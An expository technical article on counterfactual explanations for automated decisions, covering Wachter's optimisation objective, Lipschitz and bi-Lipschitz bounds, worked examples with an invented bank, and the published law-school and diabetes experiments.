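# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers: Wachter's formulation and Lipschitz constraints for realistic changes

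## Counterfactual explanations and Lipschitz bounds in plain terms

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for an automated decision to come out another way. In the usual example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have lent the money at an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this kind during a legal debate over whether the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. They argued that an applicant who knows which facts led to a refusal, and which other facts would have led to a loan, can understand the decision, contest it or plan around it without seeing the inside of the model, which may consist of millions of interacting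 numbers.

Many changes could have secured the loan, so the definition needs a way to choose among them. Wachter and colleagues chose the smallest, the "closest possible world" in which the decision changes. Let x be the applicant's features as a list of numbers, from which a classifier computes a score f(x). The decision depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. If the threshold is zero and the bank lends whenever f(x) is zero or more, the inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. A counterfactual x' is an altered version of x that receives the other decision. The basic counterfactual explanation is the nearest such x', which a computer finds by solving an optimisation problem.

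An invented bank makes this concrete. It considers two features, income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and computes

f(x) = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings − 31.

An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 scores −9, and the bank refuses. With the same savings and an income of 45, the score is 0. The statement about £45,000 is therefore true of this bank, but it is not the nearest counterfactual.

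### What makes a counterfactual good

Validity means that the classifier gives x' the desired decision. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *DASH* that many search methods trade the decision off against distance and can stop at a point that doesn't get the desired decision. Proximity is how close x' is to x under a chosen distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line length of the change, while Manhattan distance adds up the changes feature by feature, and the two can favour different choices of x'. Sparsity is how few features differ between x and x'.

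Plausibility, or realism, is how well x' fits the distribution of real inputs, ideally those of the desired class. Wachter and colleagues warned that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a solution as being close to the original input. Researchers measure plausibility in several ways. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package of the same name, uses the distance from x' to the most similar training records. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the data and calculates how probable x' is under it.

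A change is actionable if the person can make it. Nobody can change their country of birth, and age only increases. Even a change that looks actionable may not work as advice. Dandl and colleagues observe that income seldom rises alone, because a better-paid job usually comes with more experience and a higher age, and the classifier may respond to those too.

Stability is the hardest of these terms to define because it depends on what changes. Stability to input changes means that two nearly identical applicants receive similar counterfactuals. Stability also matters when a person aims for x' but ends up only near it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank who learns that $14,000 would have been enough for approval. She saves $5,000 a year and reaches $14,000 at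 34, assuming that being two years older makes no difference to the model. The paper's formal condition is that the model approves every point in some box of feature values around x'.

Stability to model changes means that x' remains valid after the bank updates its classifier. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, describe an applicant who raises their income by the recommended 10,000 but is refused again after the model is retrained. Papers use these terms differently. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "stability" for similar treatment of neighbours and "robustness" for survival of a model update. *CONFEX* (2025) uses "sensitivity" for its measure of how neighbours are treated and applies "stability"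 to disturbances of x' itself.

These aims pull against one another even in the two-feature bank. Suppose that its typical successful borrower earns about £42,000 and has £9,000 saved. Four candidates for the refused applicant are then:

| Candidate x' | Income | Savings | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change both, by the shortest route | £35,400 | £12,200 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 0 |
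| Change savings only | £30,000 | £16,250 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 0 |
| Change income only | £45,000 | £5,000 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Resemble a typical borrower | £42,000 | £9,000 | 12.6 | 16.0 | 1.4 |

The first candidate is the closest by Euclidean distance, but it is not sparse. The change in savings alone is sparse, and it is the closest by Manhattan distance. But few people on £30,000 have £16,250 in savings, so the most plausible candidate is the last one, the typical borrower, which is neither sparse nor close. It is also more robust to retraining. If the constant in the bank's formula moves from −31 to −32, the three candidates on the boundary all become refusals, while the typical borrower, with a margin of 1.4, still gets the loan. For an applicant who cannot change jobs, the only option in the table is the change in savings alone, which is the candidate least like the bank's real customers.

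Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, ran into the same conflict with a real set of German credit records. When they required little more than validity and proximity, they got a counterfactual with a negative loan amount. After they added sparsity and actionability, one suggestion was to change only the applicant's age. When they also required x' to lie near the records of good-risk customers, the suggestions became more sensible but altered more features. The example covers one applicant and one classifier, so it doesn't show how common the conflict is.

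### The Lipschitz constant and the distance to the boundary

No candidate in the table is closer than 9 in Euclidean distance, and the applicant's score is −9. The two numbers agree for a reason. Hold savings at 5, so that the score depends on income alone: it is 0.6 × income − 27. Each extra £1,000 adds 0.6, so a climb from −9 to 0 takes an increase of at least 9/0.6 = 15, which is the step from £30,000 to £45,000. The number 0.6 is the Lipschitz constant of this one-feature score. In general, the Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

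|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L·|x − z|

for every pair of inputs x and z. For a smooth curve it is the steepest slope found anywhere along it.

With several features, |x − z| here means the Euclidean distance between two inputs. A linear score f(x) = w·x + b multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b. The difference between two scores is f(x) − f(z) = w·(x − z). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most |w|·|x − z|, and it reaches that bound when x − z is parallel to w. So L is exactly |w|, the length of the weight vector. For the bank, L = √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

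The distance bound now takes two lines. Let x' be any point on the decision boundary, so that f(x') = 0. Then

|f(x)| = |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L·|x − x'|,

and therefore |x − x'| ≥ |f(x)|/L.

If the score is continuous, a point beyond the boundary is at least as far away as the nearest point on it, because the straight path has to cross the boundary first. No counterfactual can therefore lie closer than |f(x)|/L. Pal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one feature at a time. If only one feature changes, it must change by at least the gap in the score divided by the Lipschitz constant for that feature. For the invented bank, this gives 11.25 for savings and 15 for income, the two single-feature rows of the table. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) gives a version for classifiers with many classes, which divides the gap between two class scores by the length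 of the difference between their weight vectors. It applies to a network whose last layer is linear and whose earlier layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The bound is exact for a linear score. For other scores, it may be far too cautious, or the boundary may really be dangerously near. Compare the bank's formula, the smooth classifier, with a sensitive classifier that adds a ripple of 10 × sin(2π × savings) to the same score. The ripple is zero at every whole number of thousands, so a bank that recorded savings to the nearest thousand could not tell the two classifiers apart from its records. Between those values, their scores can differ widely. With £5,250 in savings instead of £5,000, the applicant scores 1.2 on the sensitive classifier and gets the loan; with £5,500, the score is −8.6 and the applicant is refused again. The steepest slope is now about 64, so the bound guarantees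 only that the boundary is at least £141 away; the actual distance is about £173. An extra £173 in savings is a valid and very close counterfactual, but it is useless as an account of creditworthiness. It is much like an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that changes a model's decision without changing what the input really is.

A small Lipschitz constant alone does not solve this problem. Dividing the sensitive score by 64 lowers its Lipschitz constant to about 1 but leaves every decision and the £173 counterfactual unchanged. The division also shrinks the applicant's score from −9 to about −0.14, so the ratio |f(x)|/L stays the same. A large |f(x)| together with a small L keeps the boundary at a distance, and whether a classifier has both depends on its training.

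The constant is also hard to find for a real neural network. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) note in *A Provable Control of Sensitivity of Neural Networks* that even estimating such constants is NP-hard, so in practice it is intractable for large networks. Engineers therefore either calculate an upper limit from the network's weights, as Pal and colleagues do, or build a 1-Lipschitz network, whose design guarantees a constant of at most 1. If the upper limit is larger than L, the distance guarantee is weaker but still holds.

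### Adding a lower bound

A Lipschitz bound is a speed limit, and a function that never changes at all obeys it. A bi-Lipschitz map φ has a minimum speed too. For some constants with 0 < α ≤ β, and for all inputs x and z,

α·|x − z| ≤ |φ(x) − φ(z)| ≤ β·|x − z|.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi interpret α as the map's minimum sensitivity and β as its maximum. The lower bound prevents different inputs from sharing an output, so the map can be run backwards, and the reverse map stretches distances by at most 1/α.

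The bank's score cannot meet this condition. Someone with an income of 34 and savings of 2 also scores −9, and is a distance of 5 from the original applicant. The left-hand inequality would require 5α ≤ 0, which no positive α satisfies. Any other continuous score would fail too, because it would also give two different applicants the same score. Suppose two applicants are at opposite ends of a diameter of a circle in the plane of incomes and savings. Turning the diameter half a circle swaps their positions, so the first score minus the second changes sign. Since this difference varies continuously, it must be zero at some point during the turn, where two different applicants have the same score.

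Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that no map from n dimensions to fewer than n is bi-Lipschitz. They also describe how to look for distant inputs with nearly the same output, by taking many small steps in directions that locally leave the output unchanged. For the smooth classifier, such a direction is £4,000 more income for every £3,000 less in savings, and an applicant can move any distance along it without changing the score.

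The lower bound should therefore apply to a function with enough outputs to keep different inputs apart. One candidate is a feature map, which turns the input into a new list of numbers from which a last step computes the score. The bank could use 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings as its first new feature and 0.06 × savings − 0.08 × income as its second, which gives a bi-Lipschitz map with α = 0.1 and β = 1. The two applicants who both score −9 have the same first feature but differ by 0.5 on the second, a tenth of their original distance. The second feature preserves information that is lost in the score, though the decision still depends only on the first. A generator works in the opposite direction, turning a code, often a short one, into an input that resembles the training data. It can satisfy the lower bound even when the code is shorter than the input, because the theorem excludes only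 maps that reduce the number of dimensions.

### Three places where a bound can act

A claim that a method is "Lipschitz" is incomplete unless it says which function is Lipschitz. If it is the classifier's score, the bound sets a minimum distance to the boundary. Under stronger conditions, the score's gradient also gives the direction to the boundary. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022) studies classifiers trained with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at least cost. For a classifier that solves that training problem exactly, a step of length |f(x)| from x along the gradient, the direction of steepest change in the score, ends on the boundary. The smooth classifier behaves the same way, and moving the applicant nine units along the weights (0.6, 0.8) gives the point in the first row of the table.

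Lipschitz bounds can instead apply to a map into or out of the input space. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) bounds a feature map from below to keep it sensitive to distances between inputs, and from above to keep it smooth. The method is meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so any benefit to counterfactuals is an inference. With a generator, the search for a counterfactual takes place among the codes. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) analyses such a search with an L-Lipschitz generator, for which a step of length r in the code moves the generated input by at most L·r. Neither approach constrains the classifier, so the sensitive bank's output would fluctuate just as much on inputs from a smooth generator.

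The last possibility is to bound the rule that sends each x to its counterfactual x'. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats an explainer as a function, and one can ask how fast that function changes. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) changes x slightly and measures how far the counterfactual moves. For the smooth classifier, the nearest x' is the foot of the perpendicular from x to a straight line, so two applicants' counterfactuals are never further apart than the applicants themselves.

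However, the rule that recommends a change can jump even when the score varies gradually with x. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider an automatic check that accepts a profile photograph only if the person contrasts enough with the background. If the person is slightly lighter than the background, the smallest change that gets the photograph accepted is to make them lighter still, and if they are slightly darker, it is to make them darker. Two almost identical photographs can therefore have almost the same score but need opposite corrections. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for some continuous models, a rule cannot vary continuously with x if it always points towards a change that works whenever one is within the person's reach. For those models, such a rule cannot satisfy a Lipschitz bound.

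## Wachter's objective and how to solve it

For a linear score, the nearest counterfactual is the foot of the perpendicular from the input to the decision boundary, and a simple formula gives its location. A neural network's decision boundary has no such formula, so a computer has to search for the nearest point. Wachter and colleagues showed that the methods used to train neural networks can also do this search.

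Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the known answers for a set of example records. Wachter and colleagues leave the trained weights alone and adjust the input instead. Given a person's record x, they look for the x' that solves

min over x' of max over λ of [λ·(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')].

The target y' is the score the person needs, which is 0 for the invented bank. The first term measures how far the score of x' is from the target, in either direction. The second term is the distance between x' and the original record, measured by a distance function the designer chooses. The nonnegative number λ sets how much weight the first term has relative to the second.

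The maximum over λ turns the target into a strict condition. The refused applicant has an income of 30, savings of 5 and a score of −9. If x' is the unchanged record, the distance is 0 and the miss is 9, so the bracket equals 81λ, which grows without limit as λ increases, and the inner maximum is infinite. At an income of 45, the miss is 0, so the λ term is 0 and the bracket equals the distance, 15. Every x' with the target score therefore has the finite value d(x, x'), every other x' has an infinite one, and the outer minimum is at the nearest point with the target score. Russell (2019), one of Wachter's co-authors, writes the same problem without λ in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, as minimising d(x, x') subject to f(x') = y'.

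The equality is stricter than a loan decision requires. The bank lends at any score of zero or more, but the squared term penalises a score above the target as much as one below it. The typical borrower from the earlier table, with a score of 1.4, fails the equality even though the bank would lend to them. Russell's own method replaces the equality with an inequality, because changing a feature with only a few possible values can move x' from one side of the boundary to the other without any value putting it exactly on the boundary.

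### What λ does, worked by hand

Because a computer cannot set λ to infinity, Wachter and colleagues fix λ, solve for x', then raise λ and solve again, repeating until the score is close enough to the target. A case small enough to solve by hand shows what each round produces.

Suppose the smooth classifier gives another applicant a score of −1.414. Consider only moves in the direction of the weights (0.6, 0.8), where each £1,000 of movement raises the score by exactly 1. A move of length s leaves a miss of 1.414 − s. If d is the squared distance, the search minimises

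λ·(1.414 − s)² + s².

The derivative is −2λ·(1.414 − s) + 2s, which is zero at

s = 1.414·λ/(1 + λ).

If d is the plain, unsquared distance, the last term is s instead of s². The derivative is then −2λ·(1.414 − s) + 1, which is zero at

s = 1.414 − 1/(2λ).

| λ | Move, squared distance | Remaining gap | Move, absolute distance | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 1.286 | 0 | 1.414 |
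| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.914 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.286 | 0.129 | 1.364 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 1.400 | 0.014 | 1.409 | 0.005 |

Both columns of moves approach 1.414, but they start differently. With squared distance, a tiny move adds almost nothing to the distance term, so x' moves a little for any positive λ. With absolute distance, every pound of movement adds the same amount. Below λ = 1/(2 × 1.414), or about 0.35, that amount exceeds the reduction in the penalty, so the best choice is not to move.

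*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* derives a formula for the squared-distance step on any linear score. When the weight vector has length 1, as the bank's does, the formula gives the same factor of λ/(1 + λ). The paper compares this step with that of DeepFool, an algorithm for finding adversarial examples. On a linear score, DeepFool's step points the same way but goes exactly to the boundary, so the two steps differ only by the gap that the squared-distance step leaves.

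That gap matters because the bank still refuses the loan in every row of the table. At any finite λ, the search stops short of the target. Raising λ to about 140 with squared distance, or 50 with absolute distance, brings the score within 0.01 of zero, but a score of −0.01 is still a refusal. It is safer to set the target slightly past the threshold. With a target of 0.1 instead of 0, the applicant crosses the boundary once λ reaches 14.1 for squared distance or 5 for absolute distance.

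The right value of λ depends on the units of the classifier's score. Dividing the sensitive bank's score by 64 changes none of its decisions, but it divides every squared miss by 64² = 4,096, so the engineer has to multiply λ by 4,096 to get the same x'. This is one reason to raise λ step by step instead of fixing it in advance.

### Running the search

The complete procedure has five steps.

1. Hold the trained weights fixed and choose the target score, the distance and a small initial λ.
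2. Start x' at random values.
3. Change x' to reduce λ·(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x').
4. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and return to step 3.
5. Repeat from new random starting points, then keep the best result or several different ones.

For step 3, Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable according to past gradients. They found that any optimiser that could train the network seemed to work equally well. Adam needs the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so whoever computes the explanation needs access to the model, but the person who receives it does not. The Interpretable Machine Learning lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)* suggest replacing Adam with an optimiser such as Nelder–Mead, which needs only the model's outputs.

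The search uses random restarts because gradient descent can get stuck. Suppose someone with an income of £30,000 and savings of £3,000 applies to the sensitive bank, and the search may change only savings. As savings rise to about £3,250, the score climbs from −10.6 to −0.4, then the ripple makes it fall again. Descent from the original record stops near that peak with the loan still refused. Raising λ cannot help, since any small change in savings moves the score further from the target. Yet savings of about £4,210 would secure the loan, and a restart close to that amount would find it. The smooth bank's score rises steadily with savings, so the search doesn't get stuck there. Dividing the sensitive score by 64 makes it roughly 1-Lipschitz, but the peak stays at the same savings and the search can still get stuck at it.

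Such traps also occur in real classifiers. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) compared ten methods on small neural networks trained on four datasets, covering wine quality, diabetes, concrete and power-plant output. They deleted one to three values from each test record and filled the gaps with estimates before searching. Wachter's method produced a valid x' in 84.6% of cases on average, while every other method always did. On the power-plant data with two values missing, the success rate of Wachter's method ranged from 65% to 93%, depending on how they filled the gaps. Wrong estimates alone cannot explain these failures, because validity depends only on whether the classifier gives x' the target class.

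MCE, one of the nine other methods, also looks for the closest point across the boundary, but it uses mixed-integer optimisation, which can solve the problem exactly for a small network of this type. It succeeded every time, so the weakness was in the gradient search, not in the goal of finding the nearest counterfactual. The figure also depends on the software and settings that the researchers used.

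Leofante and colleagues then varied those settings and applied each recommended change to the true record, with the deleted values restored. In their version λ weights the distance instead of the miss, so a low λ favours validity. Larger learning rates helped, and so did requiring x' to pass the boundary by a set margin before the search could stop. They suspect that larger steps help because they carry x' further past the boundary before the search stops. But in the test that varied the margin, only about 80% of the recommended changes worked even when distance had no weight in the search.

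Russell compares the objective at large λ to a deep, narrow valley running along the decision boundary, a shape that is notoriously hard for optimisers. For the smooth bank with squared Euclidean distance, the objective curves 1 + λ times as sharply across the boundary as along it, or 101 times at λ = 100. Gradient descent needs short steps to stay stable across the valley, so it moves slowly along it. If λ starts low, x' can settle near the right part of the boundary before the valley narrows, but the last rounds are still difficult. Russell therefore keeps the condition on the score as an explicit constraint and uses an integer-programming solver. This method requires a linear classifier.

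Wachter and colleagues also use the restarts to give the person several explanations to choose from when different starting points lead to different minima. Dandl and colleagues likewise favour returning a set, since it is more likely to contain a counterfactual that suits preferences the person never stated. For a linear classifier, however, restarts cannot supply that variety because, as Russell points out, the objective is convex for every λ and has only one minimum. His method finds one counterfactual, adds a rule against repeating a change it has just used, and solves again until nothing new appears.

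### Choosing the distance

The distance term determines which of the many points on the boundary becomes the explanation. For the refused applicant, using Euclidean distance gives an explanation that changes both features, while using Manhattan distance (the L1 norm) gives one that only adds £11,250 to savings.

L1 distance leaves some features unchanged for the same reason that x' did not move at λ = 0.1. Each unit of change in a feature adds a fixed amount to the distance, so the search changes a feature only if that reduces the penalty by more than this amount. With plain Manhattan distance, the amount is 1 for both features. The search increases savings until another unit would reduce the penalty by exactly 1. At that point, an extra unit of income would reduce it by only 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so income stays the same. With squared distance, the first small change in any feature adds almost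 nothing to the distance, so the search spreads the change over all of them.

Units also matter. A change of 1 is large for a school grade on a four-point scale and trivial for an exam score in the tens. Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice the L1 distance divided by each feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD. For feature k,

MAD_k = median over all records j of |X_{j,k} − median of feature k|,

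where X_{j,k} is the value of feature k in record j. The distance is then

d(x, x') = Σ_k |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k.

The objective penalizes a change of a given size less in features that vary widely in the data than in features that hardly vary. Using the median also keeps a few extreme records from having much effect on the scale.

Suppose the bank has five customers, with incomes of 22, 28, 34, 46 and 90 and savings of 2, 5, 9, 13 and 60. The median income is 34. The deviations from it are 12, 6, 0, 12 and 56, so the MAD is 12. The same calculation gives a MAD of 4 for savings. Raising the applicant's income by 15 is now a distance of 15/12 = 1.25, while raising savings by 11.25 is a distance of 11.25/4 = 2.81, so the explanation switches from savings to income.

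Dividing by the standard deviation would switch it back. The customer with savings of £60,000 helps raise the standard deviation of savings to 21.4, against 24.3 for income, and the two changes then have distances of 0.53 and 0.62. The bank's formula and the applicant are the same in both cases. Wachter and colleagues accept that the distance should depend on the subject and the task, and they leave how to choose it to later research.

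### The law-school experiment

Wachter et al.'s first experiment shows how strongly the choice of distance can affect the counterfactual. They trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, to predict American law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law-school entrance exam, the LSAT. Researchers often use this dataset to study fairness because classifiers trained on it tend to be biased against Black students. The network's output is scaled so that 0 is the average, and for each of five students they asked what would have to be different for the prediction to be 0.

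The data code race as 0 for "white" and 1 for "black". One Black student had a GPA of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a predicted score of −0.77. The published article gives these counterfactuals:

| Distance | Race free to take any value | Race restricted to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | GPA 3.5, exam 28.1, race −0.3 | GPA 5.3, exam 28.9, race 0 |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.5, exam 39.8, race 0.4 | GPA 3.4, exam 33.4, race 0 |
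| L1, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.3, exam 34.4, race 0.1 | GPA 3.3, exam 33.5, race 0 |

In the first row, a race of −0.3 is meaningless, and the search tends to change the GPA, whose range is small, instead of the exam score. Dividing by the standard deviation mostly fixes the second problem. However, the article's formula divides each squared difference by the standard deviation rather than by its square, so the answer still depends somewhat on the units. With the L1 distance, the GPA stays at 3.3. The final explanation is that the prediction would be average if this student had an exam score of 33.5 and were white.

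Wachter and colleagues clamped the race feature to avoid fractional values. They ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then kept the closer result. Capping race between 0 and 1, as researchers on adversarial examples often do with their inputs, would have ruled out −0.3 but not 0.4. Clamping is simple for one binary feature, but ten such features would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs.

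Russell's integer program avoids trying every combination. Russell designed it for records like those in a credit dataset from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. In that dataset, "months since most recent delinquency" is either a number of months or one of three special codes, such as −7 for "condition not met". A common remedy is to replace this feature with one number and an on–off variable for each code. An unrestricted search could turn on two of these variables at once, which could not describe any customer. Russell's constraints allow either a number or a single code, so every solution translates back into a valid record.

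The MAD formula also fails for binary features. Unless the two values are equally common, more than half of the records share the median value, so the MAD is 0 and the distance formula divides by zero. This happens with race in the law-school data. Russell uses a rescaled standard deviation for such features.

Some of the published answers cannot be the nearest counterfactuals. One white student had a GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With L1 distance, the unrestricted search raised the exam score to 35.8 and moved race to 0.1, while the clamped search raised the exam score to 34.9 and left race at 0. The clamped answer is closer on both features, and the unrestricted search could have returned it. A likely cause is that L1 distance has a sharp corner wherever a feature keeps its original value. Russell notes that the minima lie at these corners, where the gradient jumps and gradient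 descent works badly.

The discrepancy is larger for a second white student, who has a GPA of 3.7, an exam score of 48.0 and a predicted score of 0.54. With plain Euclidean distance, the unrestricted search lowered the prediction to average by setting the GPA to 3.5, the exam score to 47.9 and race to 0.9, a squared distance of about 0.9. The clamped answer keeps race at 0 and lowers the GPA to −1.6, a squared distance of about 32. A point with race set to 1 and the other features almost unchanged should have been far closer, so the run with race fixed at 1 probably failed to find it.

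This affects how far the results can serve as evidence of bias. Wachter and colleagues observe that the clamped counterfactuals change the race of Black students but never that of white students. For the second student, that pattern may come from a failed search. This doesn't undermine their main point that the prediction for a person depends on race if the nearest counterfactual changes that person's race. They also warn that a prediction may depend on race even when the counterfactual leaves race unchanged. For the white students, the L1 explanations include only the exam score, although the same network responds to race. According to the slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, a designer who freezes ethnicity because nobody can change it may hide this kind of bias.

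### The diabetes experiment

The second experiment used records of women of Pima heritage, a Native American people, and a similar network that estimates the risk of diabetes as a number between 0 and 1. The network takes eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes to these inputs that would make the risk score 0.5. They used the L1 distance with MAD scaling and limited each feature to its range in the training data.

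The article gives explanations for three women. For two of them, changing only the insulin level would have been enough, to 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. The third explanation combines a glucose concentration of 158.3 with an insulin level of 160.5. These explanations are easy to read because they mention only one or two of the eight features, and Wachter and colleagues compare them to the thresholds doctors already use when telling patients about risk.

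All three counterfactuals score 0.51 instead of 0.5. This is close enough for an illustration, but if a clinic treated everyone above 0.5 as high-risk, none of these changes would take a woman out of that group. Capping each feature separately prevents an insulin level that no woman in the data had, but it still allows a combination of insulin, glucose and age that none of them had. Wachter and colleagues recognized this wider problem and warned that their method was not yet reliable for images, where a nearby solution may not look like any real picture.

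The two experiments show that the method can give short, readable answers for five students and three patients, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. The later comparison by Leofante and colleagues suggests that success depends heavily on the data.

### What the explanations are for

In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2018, Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did little to support their three aims of helping people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one. The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. They proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, because counterfactuals reveal little about other people's data or a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union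 has since ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached, and it had to enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

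The three aims require different things of a counterfactual. Someone contesting a decision may only need to know which recorded facts mattered. For example, an applicant who learns that a higher income would have led to a loan can check whether the bank recorded their income correctly. Someone trying to change a future decision needs to know what will happen after they act, which depends on how the features influence one another in the real world.

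### Ignoring causes

The objective contains no information about such influences. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change in some variables while all others stay constant, and they acknowledge that treating variables as independent is naive. They defend this assumption partly on the grounds that an accurate causal model of how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another is hard to build and to explain to a layperson, so a legal duty to provide one would be a heavy burden.

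Their other reason concerns mistakes in the data. An error in someone's recorded income does not alter their recorded savings, so it makes sense to treat errors as independent. Suppose that the errors also follow a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. The probability of a whole set of errors is then proportional to

exp(−Σ_k |x_k − x'_k| / b_k),

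where b_k is the typical size of an error in feature k. The most probable set of errors that would account for the refusal is the x' with the smallest scaled L1 distance. Under these assumptions, the nearest counterfactual tells the applicant which entries to check first. The argument fits the MAD scaling only loosely, because the MAD measures how much people differ from one another and not how often or how badly a clerk mistypes their data.

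The defence is weaker for advice about the future. Suppose the refused applicant takes a job that pays £45,000, as the counterfactual suggests, but spends £3,000 of savings on moving house. The smooth bank now computes 0.6 × 45 + 0.8 × 2 − 31 = −2.4 and refuses again. After the move, the applicant would have needed an income of £49,000. The counterfactual was true of the bank's formula, but the applicant could not raise their income without also reducing their savings.

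Wachter and colleagues concede that such dependencies between variables may undermine counterfactuals as guides to future behaviour. They suggest that changing several variables together could help, but someone still has to know which variables change together. Dandl and colleagues go further and argue that counterfactuals that ignore causes can show why a model made a decision and can expose a biased one, but are generally unsuitable as recommendations for obtaining a different outcome. At most, they may hint at the direction in which a person should try to move.

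## Why the nearest counterfactual is often unrealistic

The advice can be unrealistic because the record x' may describe a person unlike any the bank has seen. Wachter's objective has one term for the score of x' and one for its distance from x, and neither depends on whether x' could occur. Two records with the same score and the same distance from x are equally good solutions, even if one describes a typical customer and the other has a combination of features that nobody has. Capping each feature separately, as in the diabetes experiment, doesn't rule out such combinations. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) notes that very few methods give priority to plausibility.

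### Two classifiers that agree on every customer

Suppose the invented bank now has new customers and two new scores, one smooth and one sensitive. It standardises income and savings, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Each customer's two standardised values are nearly equal, so the records lie close to the line where income = savings. The approved customers centre on (1, 1) and the refused ones on (−1, −1), and each group extends up to 0.3 in either direction along the line.

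Two new coordinates make the example easier to follow:

a = (income + savings)/√2 and b = (income − savings)/√2.

The first, a, is a customer's position along the line, and the second, b, is their distance from it. In the bank's records, b has a standard deviation of 0.02 and never exceeds 0.05 in either direction. The smooth classifier's score is a, and the sensitive classifier's is a + 10b. The bank still lends when the score is zero or above.

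Both classifiers classify every customer correctly. Every customer's *a* is at least 1.11 away from zero, and the extra term 10*b* shifts a score by at most 0.5, which is too little to change a decision. Testing them on more customers of the same kind would show no difference in accuracy either.

Now take a refused applicant at (−1, −1), who scores −1.414 on both. For a linear score with weights w, the shortest step to the boundary is −f(x)·w/|w|². In the coordinates (a, b), the smooth classifier's weights are (1, 0), and its step is (1.414, 0). The sensitive classifier's weights are (1, 10), so its step is 1.414 × (1, 10)/101, or about (0.014, 0.140). Converting back to income and savings gives:

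| | Smooth classifier | Sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 10.05 |
| Nearest counterfactual (income, savings) | (0, 0) | (−0.891, −1.089) |
| Distance from the applicant | 1.414 | 0.141 |
| Distance from the line | 0 | 0.140, or 7 standard deviations |

If one standard deviation is £10,000 of income and £4,000 of savings, the smooth classifier's explanation is that the applicant needed £10,000 more income and £4,000 more in savings. The sensitive classifier's explanation is that they needed £1,089 more income and £356 less in savings. In terms of the original features, the sensitive score is 7.78 × income − 6.36 × savings, so higher savings lower the score. This is hard to see in the bank's records because savings almost always rise with income.

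The smooth classifier's counterfactual is better, but it doesn't describe a typical borrower either. The point (0, 0) is on the line, in the empty gap between the two groups, and the nearest approved customers are at about (0.79, 0.79). To resemble them, the applicant would have to move a distance of 2.53 instead of 1.414.

### A steep slope where the data hardly vary

The weight of 10 on b is only one of many that fit the data. Any score a + k·b classifies every customer correctly as long as k is between about −22 and 22, so we can't use accuracy to choose between these values. But the nearest counterfactual depends heavily on k. It is 1.414/√(1 + k²) away from the applicant and 1.414·k/(1 + k²) away from the line.

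| k | Lipschitz constant | Nearest counterfactual | Distance from the applicant | Standard deviations off the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1.414 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | (0.089, −0.109) | 1.407 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.414 | (0, −1) | 1.000 | 35 |
| 10 | 10.05 | (−0.891, −1.089) | 0.141 | 7 |

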